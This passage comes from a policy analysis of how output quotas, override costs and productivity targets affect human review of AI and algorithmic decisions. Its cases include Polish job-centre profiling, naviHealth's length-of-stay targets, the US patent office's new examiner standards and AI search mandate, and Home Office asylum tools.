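The time needed to read the advice also matters. In most of these experiments, the AI gave a single answer that people could read in a second or two. A Home Office case summary takes much longer to read, so an official in a hurry might skim it, or go straight to the transcript if the summary seems unlikely to save time.

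Explanations have the same drawback. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants made better decisions when they were told more about the basis for the advice, but having less time still harmed their decisions. Examiners who are too rushed to open a file may also be too rushed to read an explanation.

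Difficulty seems to increase reliance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people were more likely to seek automated help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. This could be why Hua and colleagues found a significant rise in changed answers only in their harder face-matching test. Examiners face many difficult tasks, such as deciding whether an invention was obvious or whether a claimant's account is credible.

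Whether greater reliance helps or hurts depends on the aid's accuracy. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, about 8 percent of the aid's verdicts were wrong, close to the 9 percent of asylum summaries that specialists withdrew in the Home Office pilots. When an aid is this accurate, deferring to it more often can improve average accuracy, even while people accept a substantial share of its errors.

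### From a countdown to a quota

The time limits in these experiments lasted seconds or minutes. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are normally short of time because they have many specimens to assess, not because each specimen has its own time limit. Hua and colleagues suggest testing a single limit for a whole batch of faces, citing earlier research in which such a limit did more harm than separate limits for each item.

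The conditions in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment come closest to those of a quota, because participants could spend as long as they liked on one puzzle and make up the time on another. But they had no minimum output to meet and did not risk losing a job. They received a fixed $7, and the best performer in each condition won another $3.

A quota also lasts long enough for examiners to learn how a tool behaves. Over several years, they might discover where it tends to fail and check those points quickly, or they might see it succeed so often that they stop checking. A 20-minute experiment cannot show which happens, particularly when the AI makes mistakes as often as the one in the alien puzzles.

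Perhaps the most important difference is that an examiner on a quota can choose which cases to check less carefully. In the earlier example, an asylum official who had to decide 20 claims a week had time to check ten summaries properly. If the official picked the ten most likely to be wrong, those checks could catch well over half the errors. A countdown on every item removes most of this choice, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well people make it.

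In the face-matching experiment, participants were right 74 percent of the time when they called their first answer "definitely" correct, and 57 percent of the time when they said they were guessing. Their confidence was therefore only a limited guide to which answers needed checking.

Seeing the AI's answer also made people more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 34 to 44 percent after people saw the system's answer. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI, and they tended to rely on it more for the estimates they felt surest about. Examiners who check only the cases they feel unsure about could therefore skip cases where their confidence comes only from having read the AI's answer.

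## Why disagreeing with the AI takes longer than agreeing

An examiner who finds a mistake in an AI output has already spent time checking it, and rejecting the output takes more. Accepting it may take one click, whereas rejecting it can mean gathering evidence, writing reasons, getting a supervisor's approval and answering questions afterwards.

When an AI tool supplies a finished decision, an examiner who disagrees usually has to produce a replacement, which takes longer than accepting the original. Disagreement isn't always slower, though. A patent examiner who overrules an AI-drafted rejection has little to write, because an allowance needs almost no justification.

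### Signing what is probably wrong

Suppose a benefits adjudicator uses a tool that proposes a decision on every claim. Reading the claim and the proposal takes 10 minutes. Accepting the proposal then takes another 2 minutes and overriding it takes another 25, but both count the same toward the quota. Overriding therefore takes 23 minutes longer than accepting, which is almost enough time to finish two more claims by accepting the tool's proposals.

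Suppose also that the adjudicator thinks one proposal in five is more likely wrong than right, and that their estimates of the chance of error for these proposals are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. If wrongly accepting a proposal is as bad as wrongly overriding one, an adjudicator with plenty of time should override all of these, but one who is short of time can override only those they think are most likely to be wrong.

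| Weekly quota | Doubtful proposals | Overrides that fit | Suspicion needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24 | 28 | 50% |
| 140 | 28 | 18 | 68% |
| 160 | 32 | 7 | 89% |
| 170 | 34 | 2 | 97% |
| 175 | 35 | 0 | Even certainty is not enough |

At a quota of 160, the adjudicator signs 25 proposals that he or she believes are probably wrong. If the adjudicator judges those odds accurately, about 17 of the 25 are wrong. This is overreliance, but it does not come from trusting the tool. It can also happen without deference, because the adjudicator may have checked the file before signing.

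Slow overrides also weaken the reason to check in the first place. Adding their cost to the earlier checking rule gives

*p × d × (r × F + G − k × v) > m × v*

The new term, *k*, is the number of extra minutes an override takes. As before, *v* is the value of a minute and *r × F + G* is what the examiner stands to lose by missing an error. If *k × v* exceeds *r × F + G*, the examiner would accept the output even after finding the error, so no check is worth making, however quick.

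Override time matters most when checks are short. In the earlier example, a 50-minute check was worthwhile only if the examiner valued avoiding a missed error at least as much as 625 minutes of quota time. A 23-minute override raises that threshold only to 648 minutes. For a one-minute check that is just as likely to find an error, the same override raises the threshold from 12.5 minutes to 35.5. Page references and exact citations shorten checks, but they may improve scrutiny less than expected if disagreeing remains slow.

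### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple rule-based algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored the answers from 0 to 8, and the algorithm chose the profile. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

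The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in profile II had the widest choice, including training and subsidised jobs. Profile III shut about a third of the unemployed out of most programmes, and nobody could appeal against a profile, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Clerks could correct the computer's choice but rarely did, and they gave lack of time as one reason. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk might have lacked the time to work out whether the profile was wrong or to get it changed, and the evidence doesn't show which.

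Clerks also had little to gain from correcting a profile. Doing so took immediate effort, while a wrong profile left in place could not lead to an appeal. A correction might not have helped the person much either, because places on these programmes were scarce. In 2011, before profiling began, the programmes helped fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people.

The labour ministry may have deliberately made profiles hard to change. It did not manage the local job centres directly, and it introduced profiling partly to regain control over how they distributed places. Frequent corrections by clerks would have weakened that control.

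*How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish caseworkers oversaw an algorithm, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. It found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped the caseworkers' oversight. The study provides direct evidence about public officials working with an algorithm, but not about individual production quotas or modern AI.

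### NaviHealth's length-of-stay targets

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, went further and reportedly gave staff a target for keeping close to an algorithm's predictions. The staff work for naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Many of the patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance programme for older Americans. NaviHealth's staff are private employees, not public examiners, but they face a similar question when they help decide whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria for more nursing-home care.

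Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. The company's algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicted how many days of care the patient would need. A case manager ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and decided whether to press for a longer stay or recommend ending payment. A company doctor then made the final decision.

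According to internal documents, case managers had a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the predicted days. In 2023 the company tightened this to less than 1 percent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

That left case managers very little room to disagree with the algorithm. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would be 459 days. A 3 percent margin would allow about 14 extra days across all the patients, and a 1 percent margin would allow fewer than five. Extending one patient's stay by a week would exceed the 1 percent margin unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

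Even an unbiased prediction would often miss such a target. Suppose the time patients need typically differs from the prediction by five days in either direction. If all 27 patients stayed exactly as long as they needed, chance alone would put the group over the 1 percent limit about 43 percent of the time.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that the company refused most of their requests for longer stays. When staff repeatedly tried to depart from the algorithm, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload.

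UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors make the decisions to refuse coverage, based on Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures, that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients.

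The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how strongly it affected decisions comes mainly from a handful of current and former employees, at least one of whom had lost her job. The case managers in one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so they did not always keep to the algorithm's dates.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and a federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case proceed in February 2025. The surviving claims concern whether the insurer kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. It treated employee incentives and performance evaluations as relevant,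 according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, so the case may eventually reveal more about the targets.

In late 2026 the case was not yet close to trial. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company wanted to argue that the plaintiffs can't recover damages over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs say in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that they overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review they were promised.

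A May schedule in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The September order asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

News reports often say the algorithm has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces this figure to the lawsuit, where it refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm was wrong overall.

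### Neutral quotas and rewards for agreement

The benefits adjudicator's quota in the worked example is neutral, because it gives the same credit for accepting and overriding. It discourages disagreement only by making time scarce. A target like naviHealth's attaches a penalty to disagreement itself:

*cost of overriding = k × v + A*

*A* is the expected penalty for departing from the AI's answer. Under a neutral quota, *A* is zero, and giving examiners more time lowers *v*, so they override the AI more readily. Under a target that rewards agreement, extra time does not change *A*. If naviHealth had halved its caseloads, case managers could have written better requests for longer stays, but each extra day would still have counted against them.

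NaviHealth's target discouraged stays that were longer than predicted but not shorter ones, so in effect the company turned the prediction into a limit on spending. A patient who stayed longer used up some of the margin the target allowed, while one who went home early left more of it for other patients.

There are reasons to limit spending, since nursing homes had long kept some patients longer than necessary to increase their income, and many patients would rather be at home. But a case manager's disagreement is most useful when he or she has information the algorithm lacked, such as that a patient has caught pneumonia since the prediction. A limit tied to the prediction discourages case managers from acting on that information.

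### Should examiners also explain why they agree?

Agencies have good reasons to make examiners justify overrides. If two examiners receive the same proposal and one overrides it without explanation, two people in the same position get different decisions and nobody can tell why. An examiner prejudiced against claimants from a particular country could also use unexplained overrides to refuse them. A supervisor or court can test a written reason, and writing it may make the examiner realise that the objection is weak.

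However, this protects people only from the examiner's prejudice, and the tool may also be biased. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that some patients leave nursing homes early because they have poor insurance or can't pay. An algorithm trained on past stays will learn from those departures. An examiner who accepts its prediction can pass the unfairness on without explaining anything.

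Requiring reasons for acceptance as well would narrow the gap, but it could increase deference if the quota stayed the same. In the worked example, an adjudicator with a quota of 140 has time for 18 overrides a week. If every acceptance required a reason that took three minutes to write, reading and accepting 140 proposals would fill the whole week and leave no time for overrides. The agency would have to cut the quota to about 120 to return the level of suspicion needed for an override to roughly where it was.

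If examiners had to give reasons for agreeing with the AI, they might use stock phrases or let the AI write the reasons. Agreeing would then be quick again, while an examiner who disagreed would still have to write an explanation from scratch, unless the tool could draft that too. Reasons would be harder to fake if they had to cite something in the file that the AI output did not mention. The agency could limit the extra work by requiring such reasons only for decisions that go against the applicant.

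Some existing rules come close to this. Medicare officials told STAT that an insurer may not end a patient's care based only on an algorithm's prediction, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European data protection guidance that requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

A doctor's signature does not guarantee that kind of review. When naviHealth staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

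## How time saved by AI becomes a higher target: the US patent office

NaviHealth tightened its length-of-stay target from 3 percent to less than 1 percent in a year. Government agencies can also tighten their targets, and doing so because a tool has saved time is called the ratchet effect.

### Why workers may hide the time they save

The idea comes from studies of Soviet factories, where planners set each year's quota partly by the previous year's output. Martin Weitzman (1980) modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. In simplified form, his rule for the next target is

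*next target = this target + λ × (this output − this target)*

where λ is the share of any surplus that the manager adds to the target. Suppose a worker earns a $100 bonus for each case above the target, λ is one half, and the worker values money a year from now at about 10 percent less than money today. One extra case earns $100 this year. It also raises next year's target by half a case, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The bonuses lost in later years are worth about $83 today, so the extra case is really worth $17. In general, a bonus of *b* is worth only

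*b × i ÷ (i + λ)*

where *i* is the rate at which the worker discounts the future. A worker who finds a faster method may therefore do better by keeping quiet about it.

The manager could promise to leave the target alone. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when such a promise isn't binding. High output reveals that the job is easier than the manager thought, which gives the manager a reason to ask for more. The sociologist Donald Roy saw the result in an American machine shop where he worked in the 1940s. Machinists held back output because they expected the company to cut the piece rate if they earned too much.

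The patent office sets the same percentage standard for all of its about 9,000 examiners, so one examiner who works faster barely affects the next standard. Each therefore has good reason to take the bonus, unless colleagues agree to hold back as Roy's machinists did. USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) budgets about $239 million for overtime and production incentives, which reward examiners for using saved time to produce more.

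An examiner who saves two hours on a search and hides the saving, instead of finishing another case, can spend the time testing the AI's results. Concealment may therefore keep independent checks going in examination, although the ratchet theory treats it as a loss to the employer. This is an inference from theory and factory work, not a finding about examiners.

### Where the saved time can go

Suppose an AI search tool cuts a 12-hour examination to 10 hours. An agency can use the two hours by raising the quota by a fifth. It can also keep the quota and give less credit per case, 1.67 counts instead of 2. Or it can replace only 83 of every 100 examiners who leave and expect the same output. Each choice assumes that the tool saves the full two hours. The managers who raised the asylum official's quota from 14 to 26 made the same assumption.

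A public goal for cutting the backlog takes longer to affect examiners. When a director promises to halve the backlog with the help of AI, no examiner's quota changes that day, but the promise commits the office to a certain output. If the tool saves less time than expected, managers will have to get the remaining output some other way.

Cutting training is a less obvious way to get more output. The patent office does not count training hours as examining time, so moving an hour from training to examination raises the output an examiner must produce. Time per case stays the same, but the examiner loses a chance to learn about a new technology or the weaknesses of the search tool.

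### Time added in 2019 and partly withdrawn in 2025

The patent office has also loosened its targets. It increased examination time by about 9 percent on average in 2019, and from fiscal year 2020 it gave its most senior examiners, at grade 15, a lower position factor and therefore more hours per case. So the office does not always turn better performance into higher targets.

On 1 October 2025 the office introduced a new appraisal plan for examiners, which raised the output needed for a "fully successful" rating from 95 to 100 percent of the goal. The office also raised the grade-15 position factor from 1.35 to 1.45. *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Wolf Greenfield, notes that the higher standard came without a matching change in pay.

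The two changes compound for grade-15 examiners. The fishing-lure application has an expectancy of 16.6 hours, which the old factor of 1.35 reduced to 12.3 hours. Because an examiner needed only 95 percent of the goal for a satisfactory rating, they could take 12.3 ÷ 0.95, or 12.9 hours. Now the factor is 1.45 and the examiner needs 100 percent, which leaves 11.4 hours.

| Grade | Position factor | Hours at the lowest satisfactory output, fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fall |
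|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 0.70 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 1.2 |
| GS-12 | 1.00 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| GS-14 | 1.35 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| GS-15 | 1.35, then 1.45 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 1.5 |

Most examiners lost 5 percent of their time per case, and grade-15 examiners lost between 11 and 12 percent. In technologies with expectancies from 19 to 35 hours, grade-15 examiners lost 1.7 to 3.2 hours per case. If a grade-15 examiner spent about 62 examining hours every two weeks only on lure applications, their minimum would rise from roughly 124 applications a year to 140.

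Ratings changed more sharply than hours. A grade-15 examiner who scored exactly 95 percent in fiscal 2025 did enough to be rated "fully successful". The same output would score 88 percent under the new factor, and the office rates anything below 90 as "unacceptable". A score of 103 percent, which was "commendable", would fall to 96 and become "marginal". A score of 110 percent, which was "outstanding", would fall to 102 and become "fully successful".

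Examiners who already produced well above the minimum may not have changed how they work. For those who produced exactly the minimum, raising it from 95 to 100 percent reverses about 60 percent of the 2019 increase, assuming the 95 percent minimum applied throughout. According to USPTO, the new factor for grade-15 examiners brings them back closer to their position before fiscal 2020.

The office also cut the amount of work available to examiners at a time from about three months' worth to about two, and now requires them to examine their oldest case every two weeks. With fewer cases to choose from, an examiner has less room to make up for a hard case by finishing an easy one early.

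### Less credit when another office has done the work

The new plan reduced the credit for Patent Prosecution Highway applications from 2.0 counts to 1.5. These applications have claims that a patent office in another country has already found allowable. In the lure example, the new rules cut a grade-15 examiner's time from 12.9 hours to 8.6.

The USPTO says it made the cut to match credit to workload, and points out that examiners allow these applications at the first action about twice as often as others. An early allowance does take less work, but the higher rate could mean that the applications are better, that the foreign office's findings make the search easier, or that American examiners accept those findings without much checking. A lower credit makes such acceptance more likely, because half a count is worth 2.9 hours to the grade-15 examiner, around half the time usually available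 for a search.

Only about 8,500 applications a year, or 1.8 percent of filings, take this route. It matters as a precedent because the office decided that its own examiners need less time when somebody else has already examined the claims. The office could apply the same reasoning to applications that arrive with an AI search already done, although a list of similar documents is a much weaker reason to cut time than a trained examiner's judgement that claims are allowable. It has not announced a cut in examination time for those applications.

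The patent office also restricted the time credit for interviews with applicants. Examiners now get one hour of interview time for each new application, and another if the applicant pays for a further round of examination. A supervisor must approve time for any additional interview. The office held about six interviews for every ten applications it closed in fiscal 2025, so the limit matters mainly in cases that need several interviews.

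The change for reading applicants' references is harder to judge. Examiners used to get an extra hour after considering 10 or more pages of an applicant's disclosure statements, and now get it for 50 or more references. The new threshold is easier to reach if the pages listed more than five references each, and harder if they listed fewer. USPTO says it made the change to match the fees that applicants pay for long lists.

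### Quality reviews and who has time for them

The office also raised its demands on quality, increasing its weight in an examiner's rating from 30 to 40 percent. Output's weight rose by the same amount, so the two remain equal, but the weight of docket management, which covers meeting time limits on individual steps, fell from 30 to 10 percent. Output and docket management together now count for 50 percent of the rating against quality's 40, compared with 60 against 30 before.

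Supervisors must also do at least four in-depth reviews of each examiner's work every quarter, up from two. That increases the chance that someone traces an error to the examiner who made it. Sixteen reviews a year cover about 11 percent of the average examiner's 140 office actions, compared with 6 percent before. In the earlier example of a 50-minute check on an AI summary, the penalty needed to make the check worthwhile drops from five weeks of quota time to just over two and a half.

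The extra reviews also partly fix a weakness in the quality score, which used to let an examiner pass with errors in every reviewed letter. If the office has kept the same limit and formula, ten faulty letters out of sixteen would now be enough to fail. That standard is still lenient, and GAO concluded in 2025 that supervisors' reviews probably overstate the quality of examiners' work.

In addition to these reviews, supervisors must now check every first office action by examiners senior enough to sign their own, before it goes to the applicant. This "streamlined" review covers the independent claims, which define the invention without relying on other claims, and any dependent claims that the examiner considers allowable.

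The new reviews take up supervisors' time. Suppose a supervisor has twelve senior examiners who each issue 70 first actions a year. At 20 minutes each, the streamlined reviews would take 280 hours. The eight additional in-depth reviews per examiner, at two hours each, would take another 192. The total is almost twelve 40-hour weeks. These figures are invented, but the office's slides set out the new duties without allotting supervisors any time for them. Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*, also reported that supervisors were getting more tasks. Some examiners told Robertson that quality would slip.

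A supervisor who can spare only five minutes for each first action will be able to tell whether the argument reads well, but not whether the search missed something. An examiner with an AI draft is in much the same position.

### AI search becomes compulsory

The director's written testimony in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026) describes how the office expanded its AI tools over the same years.

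| Date | Examination time and goals | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | More time per application; equal weight for quality and output | Automatic classification; a search for documents like a chosen one |
| 2022 | | Similarity Search introduced |
| July 2025 | | AI search compulsory |
| September 2025 | Goal of fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications | |
| October 2025 | Higher output standard; higher grade-15 factor; less credit for some work | Trial of automated search notices |
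| February 2026 | | Three upgrades to Similarity Search |
| April 2026 | Budget aims to "virtually" eliminate the backlog | Budget includes AI agents and help with drafting office actions |
| October 2026 | | Acting commissioner promotes agents for examiners |

Examiners often used AI search before it became compulsory. An official told Washington Technology (*USPTO touts success in AI applications*, 2025) that examiners had used one AI search tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025, or about 95 times each. According to the article, the office wanted such tools to create time for more thoughtful work.

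On 24 October 2025, three weeks after the higher output standard took effect, an assistant commissioner wrote the requirement into the examination manual. The memo, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), requires examiners to run Similarity Search on every utility or plant application, the categories that cover most inventions and new plant varieties. Examiners must also include the query in the file, not just note that they used the tool. The printed search history lists every document the query retrieved.

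This record makes AI-assisted examination easier to audit, because a supervisor or an opponent in court can see what the tool offered and whether the examiner searched elsewhere. It may also make examiners worry more about overlooking an important document on the tool's list than about missing one the tool never found, since only the first mistake would show in the file. An examiner with little time has a reason to go through the list carefully and search no further.

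Examiners can refine a query by emphasizing particular passages or classification codes, and a well-chosen query may find documents that a quick one misses. The rule requires a search but no minimum effort in designing it, so an examiner in a hurry can comply by submitting the application's text and recording the results.

Some evidence suggests that the tools help. Squires credits AI with an increase in how often examiners put foreign prior art on the record. This is plausible because Similarity Search covers foreign documents that examiners may struggle to find by keyword. However, the testimony gives no figures, and examiners could be finding more foreign documents without finding the most relevant ones.

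The automated search notices have had a slower start. The trial was meant to evaluate the effect of sharing search results before examination, according to the official notice quoted in IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). By mid-April 2026 the office had accepted 76 applications for 3,200 places, even after it waived the $450 fee. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents in a notice were "at best tangentially relevant". That is a single case, but it shows what an examiner would have to sort through if the office treated such a list as part of the search.

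### From search tools to agents

The April 2026 budget describes tools that would do much more than search. They would summarize applications, help write and review office actions, and include AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Examiners would use the agents "as they see fit". Squires used the same phrase before Congress, according to an unofficial transcript of the hearing, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Crouch, 2026). Similarity Search also began as optional, and became compulsory within three years.

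At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, argued that examiners need AI because they cannot properly examine an application with a thousand claims in 17 or 18 hours. On that view, AI makes up for an existing shortage of time. It could then improve examination without freeing any hours for checking, since examiners would use the time saved to do work they previously had to skip.

In October 2026 the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, suggested a larger gain, predicting that agents could bring reviews down to a year because "you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). That figure measures how long the applicant waits, not how many hours the examiner works, and most of the current wait passes before anyone opens the file. Schindler's explanation also depends on examiners talking to applicants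 more, but a year earlier the office had limited the time it automatically credits for those conversations.

### GAO's review of November 2026

GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published on 5 November 2026, is the first outside review to cover both the higher output requirement and the wider use of AI. GAO reports that the office is trying to reduce its backlog by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training, and expanding AI search.

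The backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. Squires had told Congress that the office aimed for 688,000 by the end of September 2026. The backlog had fallen by only about 32,000 in the eleven months to August, so meeting that target would have required a further drop of 68,000 in a month.

Average waits for a final decision also grew by 11 percent over the period GAO examined. Squires had warned that waits would rise for a while because examiners were working through the oldest applications, which raise the average when they leave the queue. But if GAO used the same measure as the office, an 11 percent rise from January 2025's 26.2 months would bring the average to about 29 months, above the office's limit of 28.1. The pressure for more output is therefore unlikely to ease soon.

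GAO thinks the office is unlikely to get below 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. In an office of about 9,000 examiners, that means losing about 680 people a year instead of about 260. *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (Robertson, 2026) reported plans to hire about 900 examiners in fiscal 2026 and 1,100 the year after, so the office is not using AI to shrink its workforce. At the current rate of departures, though, most of the first group would only replace people who leave.

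Recruits also produce less for several years. Under the position factors, a grade-15 examiner must complete as much work in an hour as 2.6 recruits at grade 5 or two at grade 7. If one senior examiner leaves because of a higher target, the office needs at least two recruits to replace that output, and a supervisor has to review everything they write.

The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that heavier workloads and less training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. Their warning is credible, but the attrition figures do not show that the new standard caused departures. Attrition was 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, which ended the day before the standard took effect, and it was still 7.6 percent in the twelve months to August 2026. The standard may have stopped the rate from falling, but that is harder to test.

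Employees also had other grievances. In Crouch's transcript, Representative Hank Johnson cites a survey in which only 13.8 percent of the office's employees were satisfied with their jobs, and blames layoffs and the loss of collective bargaining rights. Squires thought the backlog itself was the biggest factor.

Attrition could limit how far an agency raises its target, because raising it too far drives out the examiners who were meeting it. But this does little to protect the checking of AI output, because examiners can also respond to a higher target by checking less, a loss the agency doesn't measure.

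### Did AI cause the higher target?

USPTO made AI search compulsory in July 2025 and raised its output standard in October. AI does not appear in the slides that set out the new standard, and Hanlon's memo on compulsory AI search contains nothing about examination time, although the timing makes it look as if the office raised the target because AI saved time. USPTO said it changed the standard so that a "fully successful" rating would mean that an examiner had met the expectations of the job. The slides refer to a memorandum on performance management from the federal personnel office, which applies to government employees generally.

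The office does not appear to have said publicly that AI justifies giving examiners less time. It also lacked evidence for this, since by April 2025 it had not assessed whether AI search helped examiners. Three months of compulsory use would have left little time to measure any time saved and raise the quota to match. A record backlog and a government-wide push on performance are enough to explain the higher standard without AI.

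AI is more clearly connected to the backlog goal. In September 2025 the office wanted fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications. By April 2026 its budget included plans to invest in AI tools to "virtually eliminate" them. The budget also adds 542 examining positions and forecasts that the average wait for a first office action will fall to 12.7 months by 2031. The production model behind the forecasts uses "revised examiner outputs", but the budget doesn't explain how much of the revision, if any, comes from AI.

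The patent office raised its goals because of savings it expected, whereas the manager in Weitzman's ratchet model raises the target after seeing good performance. Relying on expected savings could be worse for the time examiners have to check the AI's work, because the goal will remain even if the agents save less time than the budget assumes. The office has already shown that it is willing to ask for more output per examiner.

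A higher target affects an examiner in much the same way whatever the reason for it. On the lure application, the new rules cut a grade-15 examiner's time by an hour and a half, when the search had previously taken five to six and a half hours. AI would have to shorten that search by about a quarter to make up for the lost time, and by more once the examiner has run the compulsory query and read the results. The examiner would gain time to check for what the tool missed only if it saved more than that. A grade-14 examiner needs to recover only 39 minutes, but nobody has published a measurement showing that Similarity Search saves even that much.

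## What other agencies did with the time AI saved

Unlike the US patent office, the British Home Office has published estimates of how much time its AI tools save on asylum cases. It also raised officials' output targets in the same month that one of those tools reached every office. Other public bodies have used AI to speed up work that faced a deadline or a backlog. For each, it matters what the target was before, what the AI produces, how much time it saves and who measured that, what happened to the target afterwards, and whether anyone protected time for checking. The evidence comes directly from public bodies that have used or tested AI, but very little of it covers how long officials spend checking the output.

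### The Home Office raises its targets

The Asylum Policy Search tool uses a large language model to find and summarise the parts of the Home Office's country notes that are relevant to an official's question about a claimant's home country. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 officials used the tool and logged 270 cases, while a comparison group of 30 worked without it and logged 214. Officials with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

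The officials timed themselves, so the figure is rough. They also had to open the full country note before relying on an answer.

By July 2025 the tool was in every decision-making unit. Tuckett found that the ministry raised its productivity targets that month, although none of the main units was meeting its quality target. His report gives no figure for the increase and does not link it to AI.

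By a rough calculation, the time the tool saved allowed only a small increase in output. Officials in the Leeds pilot of 2022 made 2.7 decisions a week. In a 37-hour week, that is 13.7 hours per decision, including the interview and all other work. Saving 37 minutes of this would raise output by about 5 percent. But when Tuckett's inspectors surveyed decision-makers that summer, only 95 of 252 had used the tool. Averaged over all 252, the saving is 14 minutes per case, enough for an increase of less than 2 percent. Any larger increase had to come from something else, such as unpaid hours or less careful work.

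Only 12 of the 252 officials who responded agreed that their targets were at the right level, and half said they did not regularly meet them. About 22 percent thought AI tools had made them more productive. Unhappy officials may have been more likely to respond. Senior managers told inspectors the targets were achievable, but they had their own reasons to think so.

The ministry raised its targets first and only later supported them with a time-and-motion study, which times each step of a job. If the study timed officials who already used the policy search tool, the time they saved would have become part of the standard for everyone, including colleagues who didn't use it. This could create a ratchet effect even if no manager decided to raise a target because of AI.

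A simpler explanation for the timing is that in July the ministry was two months from its September deadline for getting the caseload below 50,000, and it had fewer staff. The number of decision-makers fell from 2,547 in September 2024 to 2,168 a year later, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026), while the ministry made its highest number of initial decisions since 2002. Ten of those twelve months came before the tool had reached every unit, so AI is unlikely to have replaced many of the people who left.

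High turnover also affects checking, because officials who leave early have little chance to learn where a tool tends to fail. Tuckett found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the role.

The quality figures don't show that the tool did harm. By Tuckett's calculation, reviewers rated 45 percent of sampled decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2024, 51 percent in the following year and 54 percent in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75 percent. However, only the last four months of that period came after the full rollout.

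In a separate check in August and September 2025, just after the targets rose, the ministry's senior casework team read 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 rested on too little evidence. A grant usually takes less writing than a refusal and doesn't lead to an appeal by the claimant, so hurried officials may favour granting, as hurried patent examiners do. But the sample was small and contained no refusals, and Tuckett reports no similar check from before July for comparison.

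The ministry has also cut the share of decisions it samples for quality from 3.5 to 2 percent, while adding a 2 percent sample of interviews. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth the examiner's time, the cut lowers *r*, the chance that someone traces an error. If routine sampling were the only way to trace errors, the penalty would have to be 75 percent larger to make the same check worthwhile.

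### Asylum summaries after the pilots

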